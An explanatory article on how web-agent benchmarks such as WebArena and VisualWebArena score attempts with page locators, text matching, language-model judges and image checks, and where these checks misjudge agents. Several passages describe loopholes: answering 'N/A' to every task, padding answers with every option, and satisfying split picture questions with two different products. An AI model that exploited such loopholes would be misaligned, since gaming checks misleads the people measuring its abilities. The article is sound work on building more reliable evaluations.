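Multiplying the check scores also means that one mistaken failure fails the whole attempt. Suppose a task has five checks, and each has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a correct attempt, independently of the others. A correct attempt then has a 1 − 0.98⁵ chance of failing, or almost 10%. Adding checks makes it harder for a bad attempt to pass but increases this risk.

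### The cheapest red blanket

The VisualWebArena intent is "Buy the least expensive red blanket from the 'Blankets & Throws' category". Koh and colleagues specify the function for the latest order and two required texts, the product code B0983XCYK6 and the word "Red". They don't list a locator, so it is empty in this version of the entry:

```json
{
  "url": "func:shopping_get_latest_order_url()",
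  "locator": "",
  "required_contents": {"must_include": ["B0983XCYK6", "Red"]}
}
```

Suppose the agent sorts the category by price, finds the blanket, chooses the colour and checks out. The evaluator then calls the function, which finds the new order and returns the address of its page. The evaluator opens that page and searches its content for both texts. If the agent bought a more expensive blanket, the product code is missing. If the agent put the right blanket in the cart but never checked out, the function returns an older order. The code is then missing too, unless that order included the same blanket.

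The annotator did the hard part of the task, finding the cheapest red blanket, and wrote its code into the check, so the evaluator never compares prices. This works because the catalogue on the copied site doesn't change and only one product counts as correct. If two red blankets shared the lowest price, the check would reject one of them. It would also be out of date as soon as a tester added a cheaper red blanket to the shop.

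The word "Red" is probably there because one product code covers several colours, and the customer picks one when ordering. But searching the whole page for it is a weak test of colour. If the search ignores case and word boundaries, it also finds "red" in "ordered", which an order page is likely to contain, so a blue blanket with the right code would pass. A locator for the line that states the colour would prevent this.

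### All the states, or only the last page?

Zhou and colleagues write that WebArena's evaluator examines "intermediate states", which often include the databases and the content of the page at each step. Koh and colleagues write that VisualWebArena's reward functions examine the "final webpage state". Taken literally, these descriptions would mean that WebArena replays the whole attempt, while VisualWebArena looks only at the last page.

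In practice, the two benchmarks do nearly the same thing. As OpenJarvis describes the original method, the URL evaluator reads the browser's current address, and the page evaluator opens the addresses in the configuration file and runs the locators there. Neither evaluator goes back to a page from the middle of the attempt. In VisualWebArena, the "final webpage state" includes the page of the newest order, which the agent may never have opened. Both benchmarks therefore check the state of the website after the attempt, the browser's last address and the agent's answer.

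An agent might open the correct list of merge requests at step 5 and leave it at step 6. WebArena's evaluator runs only once, at the end, so it gives the agent a 0. A reward that used every state could give it a 1, for example by running the check after each step and keeping the best result.

### Who writes the checks

Three WebArena authors, all proficient in JavaScript, wrote the programs that check pages and stored data. The annotator had to carry out each task in full and examine the states along the way, and the team often discussed difficult tasks. For questions with a written answer, two people determined the answer independently and a third settled any disagreement. The WebArena paper doesn't mention a second, independent version of the programs, although a mistake in a selector is harder to notice than a wrong name or date.

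In October 2023, about three months after the first release, they re-examined the whole dataset and corrected the annotation errors they had spotted.

Six graduate students, all co-authors of the paper, wrote the intent templates for VisualWebArena. The annotators wrote the reward functions by hand from a small set of ready-made comparisons, so for a new task they mainly had to choose the page, the locator and the required content.

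Miyai and colleagues put more effort into testing. Three annotators for each website cross-checked the tasks and discussed other possible ways to solve them. The team then repeatedly ran agents on the tasks, examined the errors and revised the tasks, because many ambiguities showed up only when an agent attempted them. Annotation took more than 300 hours, or over half an hour per task.

An annotator can catch many mistakes with two short tests. The check should return 0 on a freshly reset site and 1 after a correct attempt. The first test catches the `must_exclude` check with the typing error, and the second catches a selector that matches nothing. Neither test shows whether the check accepts correct attempts that differ from the annotator's own, so it also helps to run several agents.

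### Why checks break

A selector depends on how the site's developers built the page, which has little to do with whether the agent succeeded. If they rename the class `submission__inner`, the locator returns nothing, even though the post about the car is still visible on the page. ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, part of the documentation for a revision of the benchmark called *WebArena Verified*, argues for replacing selectors with a log of the browser's requests because selectors break easily and need constant updating. The abstract of *WebArena Verified* also lists "brittle checkers" among the reasons web benchmarks can misjudge agents.

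A redesign is less of a threat to WebArena than to most web tests because its sites run from saved images, which keep the pages as they were when the annotators wrote the selectors. The checks can break if someone upgrades the shop's software or applies them to a live site. A broken check fails every agent, so the task can look very hard when it is actually impossible to pass.

Some selectors break more easily than others. Splunk's *Selectors for multi step browser tests*, a guide for people who monitor websites, gives an example of a path that a browser generates when a developer copies an element's location. It begins with `body > app-root > div > section > app-login`, where each `>` means that the next element is directly inside the previous one. If a developer wraps the login form in another `div`, the path no longer matches. The guide recommends starting from `app-login` alone, which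 finds the form wherever it is on the page.

A selector can also be too narrow to accept every correct attempt, even on a page that never changes. Suppose the task is to add two products to the wish list. The annotator added the blanket first, so they check for it in the first row. An agent that adds the products in the opposite order fails. The result again depends on the order in which the agent worked, which is the main weakness of action matching. A selector for the whole list avoids this, but one that is too broad picks up text from elsewhere on the page, as with the word "ordered".

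Even a well-chosen selector can fail when a page loads slowly. Many pages first load a basic layout, which scripts then fill with content. WebArena's public code opens the page, waits three seconds and runs the locator. If the content takes five seconds to load, perhaps because several agents are using the same server, the locator finds nothing and a correct attempt is marked as a failure, though the same attempt may pass on the next run.

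Browser-testing tools offer a better way to wait. In Splinter, a Python library for controlling a browser, a program can check whether a text is present and set a time limit. The library keeps checking until the time runs out but returns "true" as soon as the text appears, so a fast page adds no delay and a slow one has time to load. This doesn't help when checking that forbidden text is absent, because the text is also absent from a page that hasn't finished loading. The evaluator should first wait for something that is always on the finished page, such as the product's name, and then look for the forbidden text.

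## How is text checked?

After the locator returns a text, such as a price or the body of a forum post, the evaluator compares it with the content the annotator required. If the task was a question, the text is the agent's written answer, but the comparison can be the same. Zhou and colleagues defined three comparisons for written answers and reused two of them, `exact_match` and `must_include`, on addresses and page content. Koh and colleagues added a fourth and use all four on written answers as well as on addresses and page content.

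Each comparison is a function of two inputs, the text â and the reference a*, and returns 1 or 0.

### Four ways to compare two texts

`exact_match` returns 1 only if the agent's answer â is identical to the reference answer a*. One WebArena task asks for the name of the customer with the most cancellations. The reference is "Samantha Jones", so the answer "Samantha" gets 0. The function suits answers that have a standard form, such as a name or a number.

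`must_include` returns 1 if every element of the reference occurs somewhere in the text. Another task asks for the name and email address of the customer with a certain phone number. The references are "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com", so the agent can give them in either order and write a sentence around them. In an example from Koh and colleagues, the answer "$1.99, $2.50, $10.00" scores 1 against the reference set {1.99, 2.50, 10.00} because it contains all three elements. Without "$2.50" it would score 0.

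Koh and colleagues added the function `must_exclude`, which returns 0 if the text contains any element of a forbidden set and 1 otherwise. For the same answer and the forbidden set {1.50, 2.00}, it returns 1, but it would return 0 if the agent had also listed "$2.00".

`fuzzy_match` uses a language model to judge whether the text and the reference mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues use it for "Compare walking and driving time from AMC Waterfront to Randyland", where the references are "walking: 2h58min" and "driving: 21min". A `must_include` check for the two times would accept an answer that swaps them and reject one that says "2 hours 58 minutes", while a language model can reject the swapped times and accept the different wording.

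### Right answers that fail and wrong answers that pass

When `exact_match` is wrong, it is usually because it rejects a correct answer written as a full sentence. "The customer is Samantha Jones" answers the question but scores 0. Miyai and colleagues, who reviewed WebArena's tasks before writing their own, list this among its common problems. Some tasks used `exact_match` without telling the agent to return only the answer, so agents failed for adding context to a correct answer.

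`must_include` solves that problem but accepts some wrong answers, because it searches for a string of characters and ignores where a number begins or ends. If the reference is again {1.99, 2.50, 10.00} and the agent answers "$21.99, $12.50, $110.00", all three prices are wrong. The result is still 1, because "1.99" occurs in "21.99", "2.50" in "12.50" and "10.00" in "110.00".

An agent can also pass by listing every option, because adding text to an answer can turn a 0 from `must_include` into a 1 but never the reverse. If an agent can't work out which customer has the phone number and copies out the whole customer list, its answer contains both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com" and passes. With `must_exclude`, extra text can only lower the result, so an annotator can combine the two functions to require the right prices and forbid the wrong ones. But the annotator then has to predict the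 wrong answers, and substring matching can also reject correct ones. The forbidden "2.00" occurs in "$12.00", so an agent that correctly lists a $12.00 product fails.

The *Assessor Instructions* from NIST, the US standards institute, covered padded answers in TREC-8, a 1999 evaluation of question-answering systems. Human graders had to accept an answer that came with supporting text, or even with "miscellaneous other stuff", but probably reject it if the other text interfered with recognising the answer. A substring search can't detect that interference. It also accepts a denial, such as "The customer is not Sean Miller, sean@gmail.com".

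The same weaknesses affect page content. The check for the forum post about a car requires the words "a car in NYC". A post that reads "Nobody needs a car in NYC" contains them, although it isn't a question. "Do I need a car in New York City?" is the right question, but it fails.

Text comparisons seem to be too strict more often than too lenient. *AgentRewardBench* (2025), which collected expert reviews of 1,302 web-agent attempts, found that rule-based evaluation tends to underreport success, though that result covers all kinds of rules, not only text comparisons.

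### A new price in two places

In the VisualWebArena task about the white car, Koh and colleagues use the reference "$25000 OR $25,000" because people write the amount with or without a comma. `must_include` requires every element of the set, so without the "OR" it would require both spellings. According to OpenJarvis, the separator in the configuration files is `|OR|`.

The new price has to appear in both the price field and the description, so the evaluator needs two checks. In this sketch, the address and the class names are made up:

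```json
"program_html": [
  {
    "url": "__CLASSIFIEDS__/white-car",
    "locator": "document.querySelector('.price').outerText",
    "required_contents": {"must_include": ["$25000 OR $25,000"]}
  },
  {
    "url": "__CLASSIFIEDS__/white-car",
    "locator": "document.querySelector('.description').outerText",
    "required_contents": {"must_include": ["$25000 OR $25,000"]}
  }
]
```

If the agent changes the price field but not the description, the first check returns 1 and the second returns 0, so the product is 0.

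The checks still miss two mistakes. If the agent types an extra zero in both places, both checks pass because "$250000" contains "$25000". If the agent adds the new price to the description but leaves the old one there, the second check passes although the description gives two prices. If the old price was $30,000, a `must_exclude` check for "$30000" and "$30,000" would catch the second mistake. It needs no "OR", because either spelling is enough to fail the attempt. But it would also fail an agent that wrote "Reduced from $30,000 to $25,000", which many sellers would consider a good update. The annotator has to decide whether the intent allows that.

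### Comparing addresses

A web address is also text, so the evaluator can check it with the same functions. For the list of merge requests, Zhou and colleagues apply `exact_match` to the browser's current address.

The part before the question mark identifies the page. The part after it consists of parameters, each with a name and a value, and an `&` separates one parameter from the next. Websites generally read parameters by name, so their order makes no difference to the page. If the site shows open merge requests by default, these three addresses, the first of which is the reference, all lead to the same list:

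- `gitlab.com/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze`
- `gitlab.com/merge_requests?assignee_username=byteblaze&state=opened`
- `gitlab.com/merge_requests?state=opened&assignee_username=byteblaze`

An exact comparison accepts only the first URL. The agent's final URL may depend on whether it followed a link or set the filters by hand, so the check can penalise a correct route, as action matching does. A slash at the end of the path, or `https` where the reference has `http`, has the same effect.

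WebArena's public code compares addresses less strictly than the paper describes. It removes any trailing slash and splits the address at the question mark. It then tests whether the agent's address contains the reference's site and path, and looks up each of the reference's parameters by name. All three addresses above pass this check.

The code ignores any parameters that the reference doesn't mention. If the agent's address ends in `assignee_username=byteblaze&state=merged`, the browser shows only merge requests that have already been merged, but the check still returns 1. The path comparison is a substring search, so a reference that ends in `/f/nyc` would also match a forum section called `/f/nycbikes`.

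There is no general rule for deciding whether two different paths lead to the same page. A site might show the list both under `/merge_requests` and in a section of the user's dashboard, or identify the user by a number instead of a name. The annotator has to find these alternatives by trying out the site and list them in the check. Some pages also filter a list with a script that leaves the address unchanged, so the evaluator has to check the content of the page instead.

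### Asking a language model

For `fuzzy_match`, the evaluator fills in a prompt and sends it to a language model. In their prompt, Zhou and colleagues ask the model to help a teacher grade a student. The intent is the question, a* is the reference answer and â is the student's answer. The model is told that the student may use different wording and has to judge whether the answer is "semantically equivalent to the reference answer". It must conclude with "correct", "incorrect" or "partially correct".

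Only the verdict "correct" scores 1. An agent that finds two of three requested facts may get the verdict "partially correct", which scores 0 because each task is scored as a whole, as either a success or a failure. The line between "correct" and "partially correct" therefore matters a great deal. The program that reads the verdict must look for "partially correct" and "incorrect" first, because both contain the word "correct".

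The walking and driving task needs two calls, one for each reference. The model judges whether the answer is equivalent to the reference, but each reference contains only half of the information requested in the intent. In the first call, the model has to treat an answer with both times as equivalent to "walking: 2h58min", which a very literal model could refuse to do.

`fuzzy_match` only compares two short texts, one of which a person has already worked out, whereas the model judge in *ClawBench* decides whether the whole attempt succeeded. Koh and colleagues also use `fuzzy_match` for more open-ended tasks, such as adding a comment that describes an image. The agent can word such a comment in many ways, so a list of required words would be a poor test.

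The benchmarks use different models for the comparison. Zhou and colleagues used gpt-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Koh and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo, and Miyai and colleagues used GPT-4o.

### How reliable the model's verdicts are

Zhou and colleagues tested `fuzzy_match` in two ways. First, they checked 40 examples by hand and agreed with the model on 39, an accuracy of 97.5%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate extends to about 13%.

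The second test covered dates and durations. WebArena uses GPT-4 to check answers in 82 tasks, and in 49 of them the answer is a date or duration, so the model only has to match the same value written in different formats. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program that produced the same date in many forms, such as "Nov 3, 2022", "2022-11-03" and "3rd of November, 2022", and did the same for durations. They also added randomly chosen wrong answers. On 900 examples of each kind, gpt-4-0613 and a later version, gpt-4-1106-preview, made no mistakes.

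This is good evidence that the model recognises different formats, but weaker evidence that it catches wrong answers. A date chosen at random is usually far from the right one, while an agent is more likely to be off by a day, or to give a driving time of 27 minutes instead of 21.

Miyai and colleagues checked every `fuzzy_match` verdict in their benchmark for three agent models on 24 tasks each. People agreed with 70 of the 72 verdicts (97.2%). In both disagreements, the reference had a product's official name and the comparison rejected the agent's common short form. In WebArena, they also found cases where GPT marked an answer wrong because of a superficial difference in format, although the main reason for using a model is to tolerate such differences.

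The model's errors have a limited effect on a benchmark's overall score because few tasks depend on it. If it misjudges one answer in 40, about two of the 82 WebArena verdicts that depend on it are wrong, which can shift the success rate by 0.25 percentage points. At an error rate of 13%, about 11 verdicts are wrong and the shift can reach 1.3 points. A 0.25-point error hardly matters when comparing an agent that completes 14% of the tasks with people, who complete 78%, but a 1.3-point error could reverse the order of two agents with similar scores.

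A model comparison can also return different verdicts for the same answer. Language models usually sample their output, so a borderline answer may be judged "correct" on one run and "partially correct" on the next. Lowering the temperature reduces this variation but may not remove it on a commercial service. Some verdicts may also change if a tester replaces gpt-4-0613 with a newer model, so the new success rate is not strictly comparable with the old one. The two versions that Zhou and colleagues tested agreed perfectly on dates and durations, but they may not agree on a description of an image. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* gives stability and freedom from sampling variance as its reasons for dropping model comparisons from the revised benchmark.

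### Tasks that cannot be done

In WebArena, the `fuzzy_match` prompt defines "N/A", the reference answer for an impossible task, as "not achievable". The model can therefore accept "The website doesn't list a phone number" when the task asks for the shop's number.

An agent can get credit for answering "N/A" without opening a single page. The success rates in the original paper imply that WebArena has 36 impossible tasks (GPT-4's 44.44% is 16 of 36, and its 77.78% is 28 of 36), so an agent that answers "N/A" to everything scores 36/812, or 4.4%. TEXT-BISON-001, a Google model that did attempt the tasks, scored 5.05% in the original experiments. When the best agents scored 14%, a tester could easily have mistaken a tendency to give up for some ability to use websites.

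Koh and colleagues made this harder by requiring the agent to explain why the task is impossible, and `fuzzy_match` compares its reason with the annotator's. If the shop's telephone task had this rule, "The site gives no phone number" would pass, while a bare "N/A" or "I could not log in" should fail. A correct reason may also fail if the annotator didn't think of it. For example, a purchase may be impossible both because the product is sold out and because it costs more than the user's limit, but the reference may list only one of these reasons.

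WebArena's public code now combines the two rules. A bare "N/A" passes immediately. For any other answer, a separate function, which OpenJarvis lists as `ua_match`, uses a model to compare the agent's reason with the annotator's note. This helps agents that explain their reasons in their own words but doesn't stop one that answers "N/A" to everything. ServiceNow's *Evaluation* replaces "N/A" with explicit status codes.

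All these rules work only if the annotator was right to call the task impossible. If the task can be done, the check fails every agent that completes it.

### Converting texts to a common form

Many of the mistakes above arise because the same value can be spelled in several ways. Normalising means converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them. If n is the conversion, the comparison returns 1 when n(â) = n(a*), even if the original spellings differ.

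The simplest conversion changes all letters to lower case and removes spaces at the ends. WebArena's public code does this and also strips quotation marks from around an answer. `exact_match` therefore accepts "samantha jones", although the paper's definition requires identical texts. Ignoring case can also create false matches, as in the blanket task, where "Red" matches the last three letters of "ordered".

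Numbers need more normalization because the same number can be written in several ways. Inspect, testing software from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has an option to compare numbers instead of text. It first removes currency symbols, the commas between thousands, and asterisks and underscores that a model may have added as formatting. "$25,000", "25000" and "$25000" all become 25000, so the annotator of the car task wouldn't have needed an "OR".

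This table applies `exact_match` to a few pairs of texts, first as they stand and then after a conversion of case, dates and currencies:

| Reference | Text | As it stands | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha Jones | samantha jones | 0 | 1 |
| $25,000 | 25000 | 0 | 1 |
| 2022/11/03 | 3rd of November, 2022 | 0 | 1 |
| $25,000 | $250000 | 0 | 0 |
| $25,000 | €25,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Samantha Jones | The customer is Samantha Jones | 0 | 0 |

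The fourth pair shows an advantage over `must_include`, which accepts the extra zero. The fifth is a new mistake, caused by dropping the currency symbol, which is harmless in a shop that sells only in dollars but not in a task that involves converting dollars to euros. The European spelling "1,99" also causes an error, because removing the comma turns it into 199. Dates can be ambiguous too, since "03/11/2022" is 3 November in Britain and 11 March in the United States, and the program has to use one format or the other.

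Normalising could also replace the language model in much of WebArena. Of the 82 tasks that use GPT-4, 49 (60%) have a date or a duration as the answer. Zhou and colleagues could generate the different formats with an ordinary program, and another could convert most of them back to a standard one, with the same result on every run. A language model would still be better at handling unexpected formats, such as "just under three hours".

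The last pair in the table still fails because the conversion doesn't remove the words around the name. For numbers, a program can avoid this problem by extracting every number from the answer and comparing complete numbers. The price list check then returns 1 only if the agent's set of numbers equals {1.99, 2.50, 10.00}. The order of the prices doesn't matter, "$21.99" no longer counts as "1.99", and an agent that lists every price in the shop fails. *WebArena Verified* replaced substring matching with similar comparisons that account for the type of data. Extracting names and other free text is harder because the program can't easily tell which words are the answer.

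### Stating the format in the task

A benchmark designer can also tell the agent to answer in a form that is easy to check. Where Miyai and colleagues wanted an exact match, they added an instruction such as "Provide only the answer without any additional words." An agent that replies with a full sentence still gets 0, but the score now reflects a failure to follow an instruction.

ServiceNow also specifies the answer format in the intent. In one revised task, the agent must return the number of successful orders for each month from May to December 2022, as a list in which each entry has a "month" field and a "count" field. A program can compare this list with the reference value by value, without a language model.

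The score then depends partly on how well an agent follows formatting instructions. That is a useful skill, but a person who asked the same question would probably accept the numbers in any readable form. Scoring this way can also put some agents at a disadvantage. Miyai and colleagues found the output format of an agent called Browser-Use hard to control, though they also found many errors when they read its answers by hand.

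ServiceNow rewrote the questions that no answer format could make checkable. One originally asked for the main criticisms of a product, with the relevant sentences from its reviews. The new version asks for the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check those titles exactly, but the agent can now find the reviews by their star ratings without reading them. The original task required it to recognise criticisms, including any in four-star reviews, and decide which were the main ones.

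## How are images checked?

On some pages, only a picture shows what the evaluator needs to check. After an agent adds a green polo shirt to a wish list, the HTML for the shirt's picture might be:

```html
<img class="product-image-photo" src="/media/4471.jpg"
     alt="Men's Short Sleeve Polo Shirt">
```

Here `src` is the address of the picture file, and `alt` is the text that screen readers read aloud in place of the picture. Neither includes the colour. A `must_include` check for "green" would reject this shirt and accept a white one from a brand called Evergreen. Koh and colleagues built VisualWebArena around tasks like this, so they needed functions that check the picture itself.

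The evaluator opens a page and runs a locator, as it does for text. The locator can select every `img` element on the page or only those of one class, such as `product-image-photo`. An `img` element contains the picture's address but no pixels, so the evaluator must also fetch and decode the file. It then passes the pixels to one of two functions. `eval_vqa` asks a vision model a question about the picture, and `eval_fuzzy_image_match` compares the picture with one that the annotator supplied.

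### Questions about a picture

VQA stands for visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question about it and replies in words. Koh and colleagues use BLIP-2-T5XL, a model from 2023 that connects an image model to a fairly small language model. The annotator writes the question and the expected answer in advance, and the function then works in three steps:

1. It gives the model the picture and the question.
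2. The model produces a short answer.
3. The function returns 1 if the answer contains the expected word or words, and 0 otherwise.

The wish-list task comes with a picture of a man in a green polo shirt. Its two questions are "Is this a polo shirt? (yes/no)" and "Is this shirt green? (yes/no)", and the expected answer to both is "yes". If the agent has added a green polo shirt, the model should answer "yes" twice, and the score is 1 × 1 = 1. If the agent has added a white polo shirt, the second answer should be "no", which makes the score 0.

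These questions are much easier than the task. The agent has to recognise what the man is wearing and find something like it in a shop with about 90,000 products. The annotator has already decided that the result should be a green polo shirt, so the model answering the questions only has to confirm two properties of a picture. That decision also determines what counts as "something like it". A dark green polo shirt with a striped collar should pass, but a green T-shirt should fail, even though some people would call it similar enough.

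The third step has the same weakness as `must_include`. If the question is "What color is this shirt?" and the expected answer is "red", "multicolored" passes because its last three letters are "red". If the expected answer is "blue", "navy" fails. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (Ye et al., 2026) calls this kind of problem "evaluator-dependent instability", since a model's score on short answers varies with the marking method. The words "(yes/no)" in the wish-list questions avoid most of this problem by steering the model towards two possible answers. But if the expected answer is "no", "not sure" and "unknown" would still pass because both contain "no".

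A program can also calculate how likely a "yes" is instead of reading a generated answer. OpenDCAI's *ImageVQAScoreEvaluator* (2025), a tool that rates how well an image matches a description, gives an older BLIP model "yes" and "no" in turn as candidate answers and calculates the relative probability of "yes". A tester could then accept a shirt that scores 0.99 and have a person check one that scores 0.55, while `eval_vqa` would probably treat both as a "yes".

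### When the locator returns several pictures

A wish list can contain several products, so the evaluator needs a rule for combining the answers. Requiring a "yes" for every picture would fail an agent whose user already had a lamp on the list. In at least some VisualWebArena tasks, one matching picture is enough. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025), a study of models that verify agents' work, describes this rule for tasks in which the agent must find and open a page with a picture of a certain object. The original evaluator showed BLIP-2 every image on that page and gave a score of 1 if any of them matched. Many of the images were small, unrelated thumbnails, some outside the visible part of the page, and BLIP-2 frequently marked at least one of them as a match.

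This is to be expected even from a fairly accurate model. Suppose it wrongly answers "yes" for 2% of unrelated pictures, with independent errors. On a page with 30 such pictures, the chance of at least one wrong "yes" is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, compared with 2% on a wish list with a single product. A narrow locator therefore matters even more for pictures than for text.

The rule has another consequence when a check contains two questions. Koh and colleagues list the polo question and the colour question as separate calls on the same selection of pictures. If one matching picture is enough for each call, two different pictures can satisfy them:

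| Products on the wish list | A polo shirt? | Green? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green polo shirt | yes | yes | 1 |
| White polo shirt | yes | no | 0 |
| Green T-shirt | no | yes | 0 |
| White polo shirt and green T-shirt | yes, the first | yes, the second | 1 |

The last agent passes even though it never found a green polo shirt. An agent that adds every shirt it sees will probably pass too, just as an agent that copies the whole customer list passes a `must_include` check.

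In symbols, let p(i) be 1 if the model says that picture i shows a polo shirt, and let g(i) be 1 if it says that the shirt in picture i is green. Separate questions give

score = [max over i of p(i)] × [max over i of g(i)]

where the two maxima can come from different pictures. The intent requires one picture with both properties:

score = max over i of [p(i) × g(i)]

The annotator can get the second result with the existing function by asking one question, "Is this a green polo shirt? (yes/no)". The model's answer then depends on both properties, which may make it less reliable.

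A broken locator does less harm here than in a `must_exclude` check. If it selects no images, none can match, so the attempt fails. A tester is more likely to notice a task that every agent fails than one that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

For the navigation tasks, *Let's Think in Two Steps* added a check that the agent had reached the right kind of page, such as a post's comments section. To avoid rejecting correct attempts, the check looks for web addresses or page elements shared by all such pages. One agent's success rate rose from 41% to 47% after this change and many other repairs, including clearer instructions and drop-down menus that respond to clicks. The stricter picture check can't have caused the rise, because an extra condition can only turn a success into a failure.

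### Comparing a picture with a given one

Some tasks require specific pictures. In one VisualWebArena task, the user supplies several images with the intent "Create a post for each of these images in the most related forums". Any photograph of a dog on a beach would pass a check that only asked "Is this a dog on a beach?" VisualWebArena therefore uses `eval_fuzzy_image_match`, which measures how similar the posted picture is to the supplied one.

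`eval_fuzzy_image_match` compares images by structural similarity (SSIM), a measure that Zhou Wang, Alan Bovik and colleagues introduced in *Image quality assessment* (2004). The simplest measure would be the mean squared error, the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, but it is a poor guide to what people notice. *Structural similarity index*, a worked example from the Python image library scikit-image, shows two altered versions of a picture that have the same mean squared error but very different SSIM values.

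For two pictures of equal size, with one brightness value from 0 to 255 per pixel, the formula is:

SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) × (2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

- μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the first and second picture.
- σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, which measure how far the brightness values spread around the mean. A flat grey picture has a standard deviation of 0.
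- σ₁₂ is the covariance. It is large and positive if the two pictures are bright in the same places and dark in the same places, and near 0 if their patterns are unrelated.
- C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable when the other terms are close to 0. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, uses the factors 0.01 and 0.03 from the original work, so C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5.

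The terms with μ compare brightness, and the terms with σ compare contrast and pattern. Identical pictures have an index of exactly 1. `eval_fuzzy_image_match` returns 1 if the index is above a threshold t between 0 and 1, such as 0.8, and 0 otherwise.

In the first example, the second picture is a copy of the first in which every pixel is 20 levels brighter. The means are 100 and 120, both standard deviations are 20, and the covariance is 400:

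SSIM = (24,006.5 / 24,406.5) × (858.5 / 858.5) ≈ 0.98

The brighter copy passes. In the second example both means are 100 and both standard deviations are 20, but the covariance is only 40 because the patterns have little in common:

SSIM = (20,006.5 / 20,006.5) × (138.5 / 858.5) ≈ 0.16

This picture fails, although its average brightness and contrast match the original's. The index shows the same tolerance on a real photograph. *Problems using SSIM for image quality comparisons* reproduces scores from the website of one of the index's inventors, where a shift in brightness scored 0.988 and a change in contrast with the same mean squared error scored 0.913.

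In practice, a program applies the formula to one small part of the picture at a time. TensorFlow's version uses a window of 11 by 11 pixels, in which the central pixels count most. It repeats the calculation across the picture and averages the results.

Averaging the index over windows can make the wrong picture pass. In a window that is plain white in both pictures, the means are equal and the other terms are 0, so the index is 1. If two unrelated drawings on white paper are both blank in 80% of the windows and score 0.16 in the rest, the average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.16, or about 0.83, which is above the threshold.

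SSIM can also miss differences in colour, because programs often convert pictures to shades of grey before they apply the formula. A red shirt and a green shirt of equal brightness then have the same pixel values, so SSIM would be a poor way to check the colour of the polo shirt.

### Cropped, resized and shifted pictures

SSIM compares two pictures position by position, so moving the content affects the score more than changing its brightness. This table gives three more alterations of a picture whose pixel values have mean 100 and standard deviation 20. All three keep the mean at 100.

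| Alteration | New standard deviation | Covariance | SSIM | Result at t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the contrast | 10 | 200 | 0.82 | 1 |
| Fine detail lost by shrinking and enlarging | 15 | 225 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Stripes one pixel wide, moved sideways by one pixel | 20 | −400 | −0.86 | 0 |

The stripes are an extreme case. Their columns alternate between brightness 80 and 120, so shifting them by one pixel puts every light column where a dark one was. A person would see no difference. In an ordinary photograph, brightness changes more gradually, so a one-pixel shift has less effect.

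The formula compares corresponding pixels, so the program must resize one of the images if their dimensions differ. If the forum displays a reduced copy, the program has to enlarge the copy or shrink the original, and neither restores the detail that the forum discarded. A correct picture can fall below the threshold as a result, as the second row of the table shows.

Cropping removes content and moves what remains. Suppose a site cuts 30 pixels from the left of a picture 600 pixels wide, and the evaluator stretches the rest back to 600. A detail in the middle of the original moves about 16 pixels, more than the width of an 11-pixel window. Most windows in the left half then cover different parts of the scene in the two images.

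This matters less for the forum task than it might seem, because the agent normally posts the file it received and has no reason to edit it. The risk comes from the site, which shows a small preview in the forum's list, so the annotator should select the full picture on the post's own page. Old posts are unlikely to cause false matches, because the same picture is probably not on the forum already. Koh and colleagues took the images in their intents from royalty-free sources and from MS-COCO, a research collection of photographs.

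The image comparison also doesn't check where the agent posted the picture. The annotator has to decide which forum is "most related" and check it through the address. A photograph of a cat asleep among tomato plants could reasonably go to a forum about cats or one about gardening. If the evaluator opens only the cat forum, a post in the gardening forum fails no matter how well the images match.

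According to Wikipedia's article on SSIM, the index's inventors recommend a variant called CW-SSIM for images that a site has scaled, shifted or rotated, because it is insensitive to these changes. A checker can also compare features that a neural network has learned to extract. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) does this with two measures, DreamSim and DINO, to rate how closely an agent has reproduced a target image. Learned measures can tolerate a moved object better than a pixel comparison can, but they may also give a high score to a different photograph of a similar scene, which would be a mistake if the user asked for one exact image.

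### Choosing the threshold

Koh and colleagues define the threshold t only as a number between 0 and 1. Raising it rejects more wrong pictures, but also more compressed or resized copies of the right one. An annotator can pick a value by trying a few examples. In *A Statistical Approach to Obtaining a Data Structural Similarity Index Cutoff Threshold*, Pinard, Baker and Hammerling instead used a statistical method to set the cut-off for a version of the index, so that they could tell whether compression had visibly altered images of climate data.

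A good threshold can stop working when the software changes. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, used SSIM to test the program that makes its thumbnails. According to a maintenance request on Wikimedia Phabricator, even minor security updates broke the tests, and the developers had to adjust the thresholds case by case. VisualWebArena avoids this problem on the website's side by using saved copies of sites. The evaluator's software can still vary, and *Problems using SSIM for image quality comparisons* reports that widely used implementations don't reproduce the original scores. A picture that scores 0.81 with one library could score 0.79 with another and fail.

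A benchmark can avoid a sharp cut-off by using the similarity as the reward. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), which tests agents on the Windows operating system, gives continuous rewards for some tasks. In one, the agent captures a frame from a video and sets it as the desktop background, and the evaluator measures how similar the result is to a reference image. This works for tasks where results vary in quality. It would suit the forum task poorly, because an agent could get 16% of the credit for posting an unrelated picture.

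### How far to trust BLIP-2

The main advantage of `eval_vqa` is that it can accept products nobody has listed as correct answers. Koh and colleagues considered it infeasible to list the product code of every green hoodie under $10. A question about the picture and a check of the price cover all of them, including any that a tester adds to the shop later.

The verdict depends on BLIP-2, a small vision model from 2023. No one seems to have published how often it answers VisualWebArena's questions wrongly. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that 3 of 23 attempts scored as failures on the benchmark had succeeded, but that count covers text and address checks as well as image checks.

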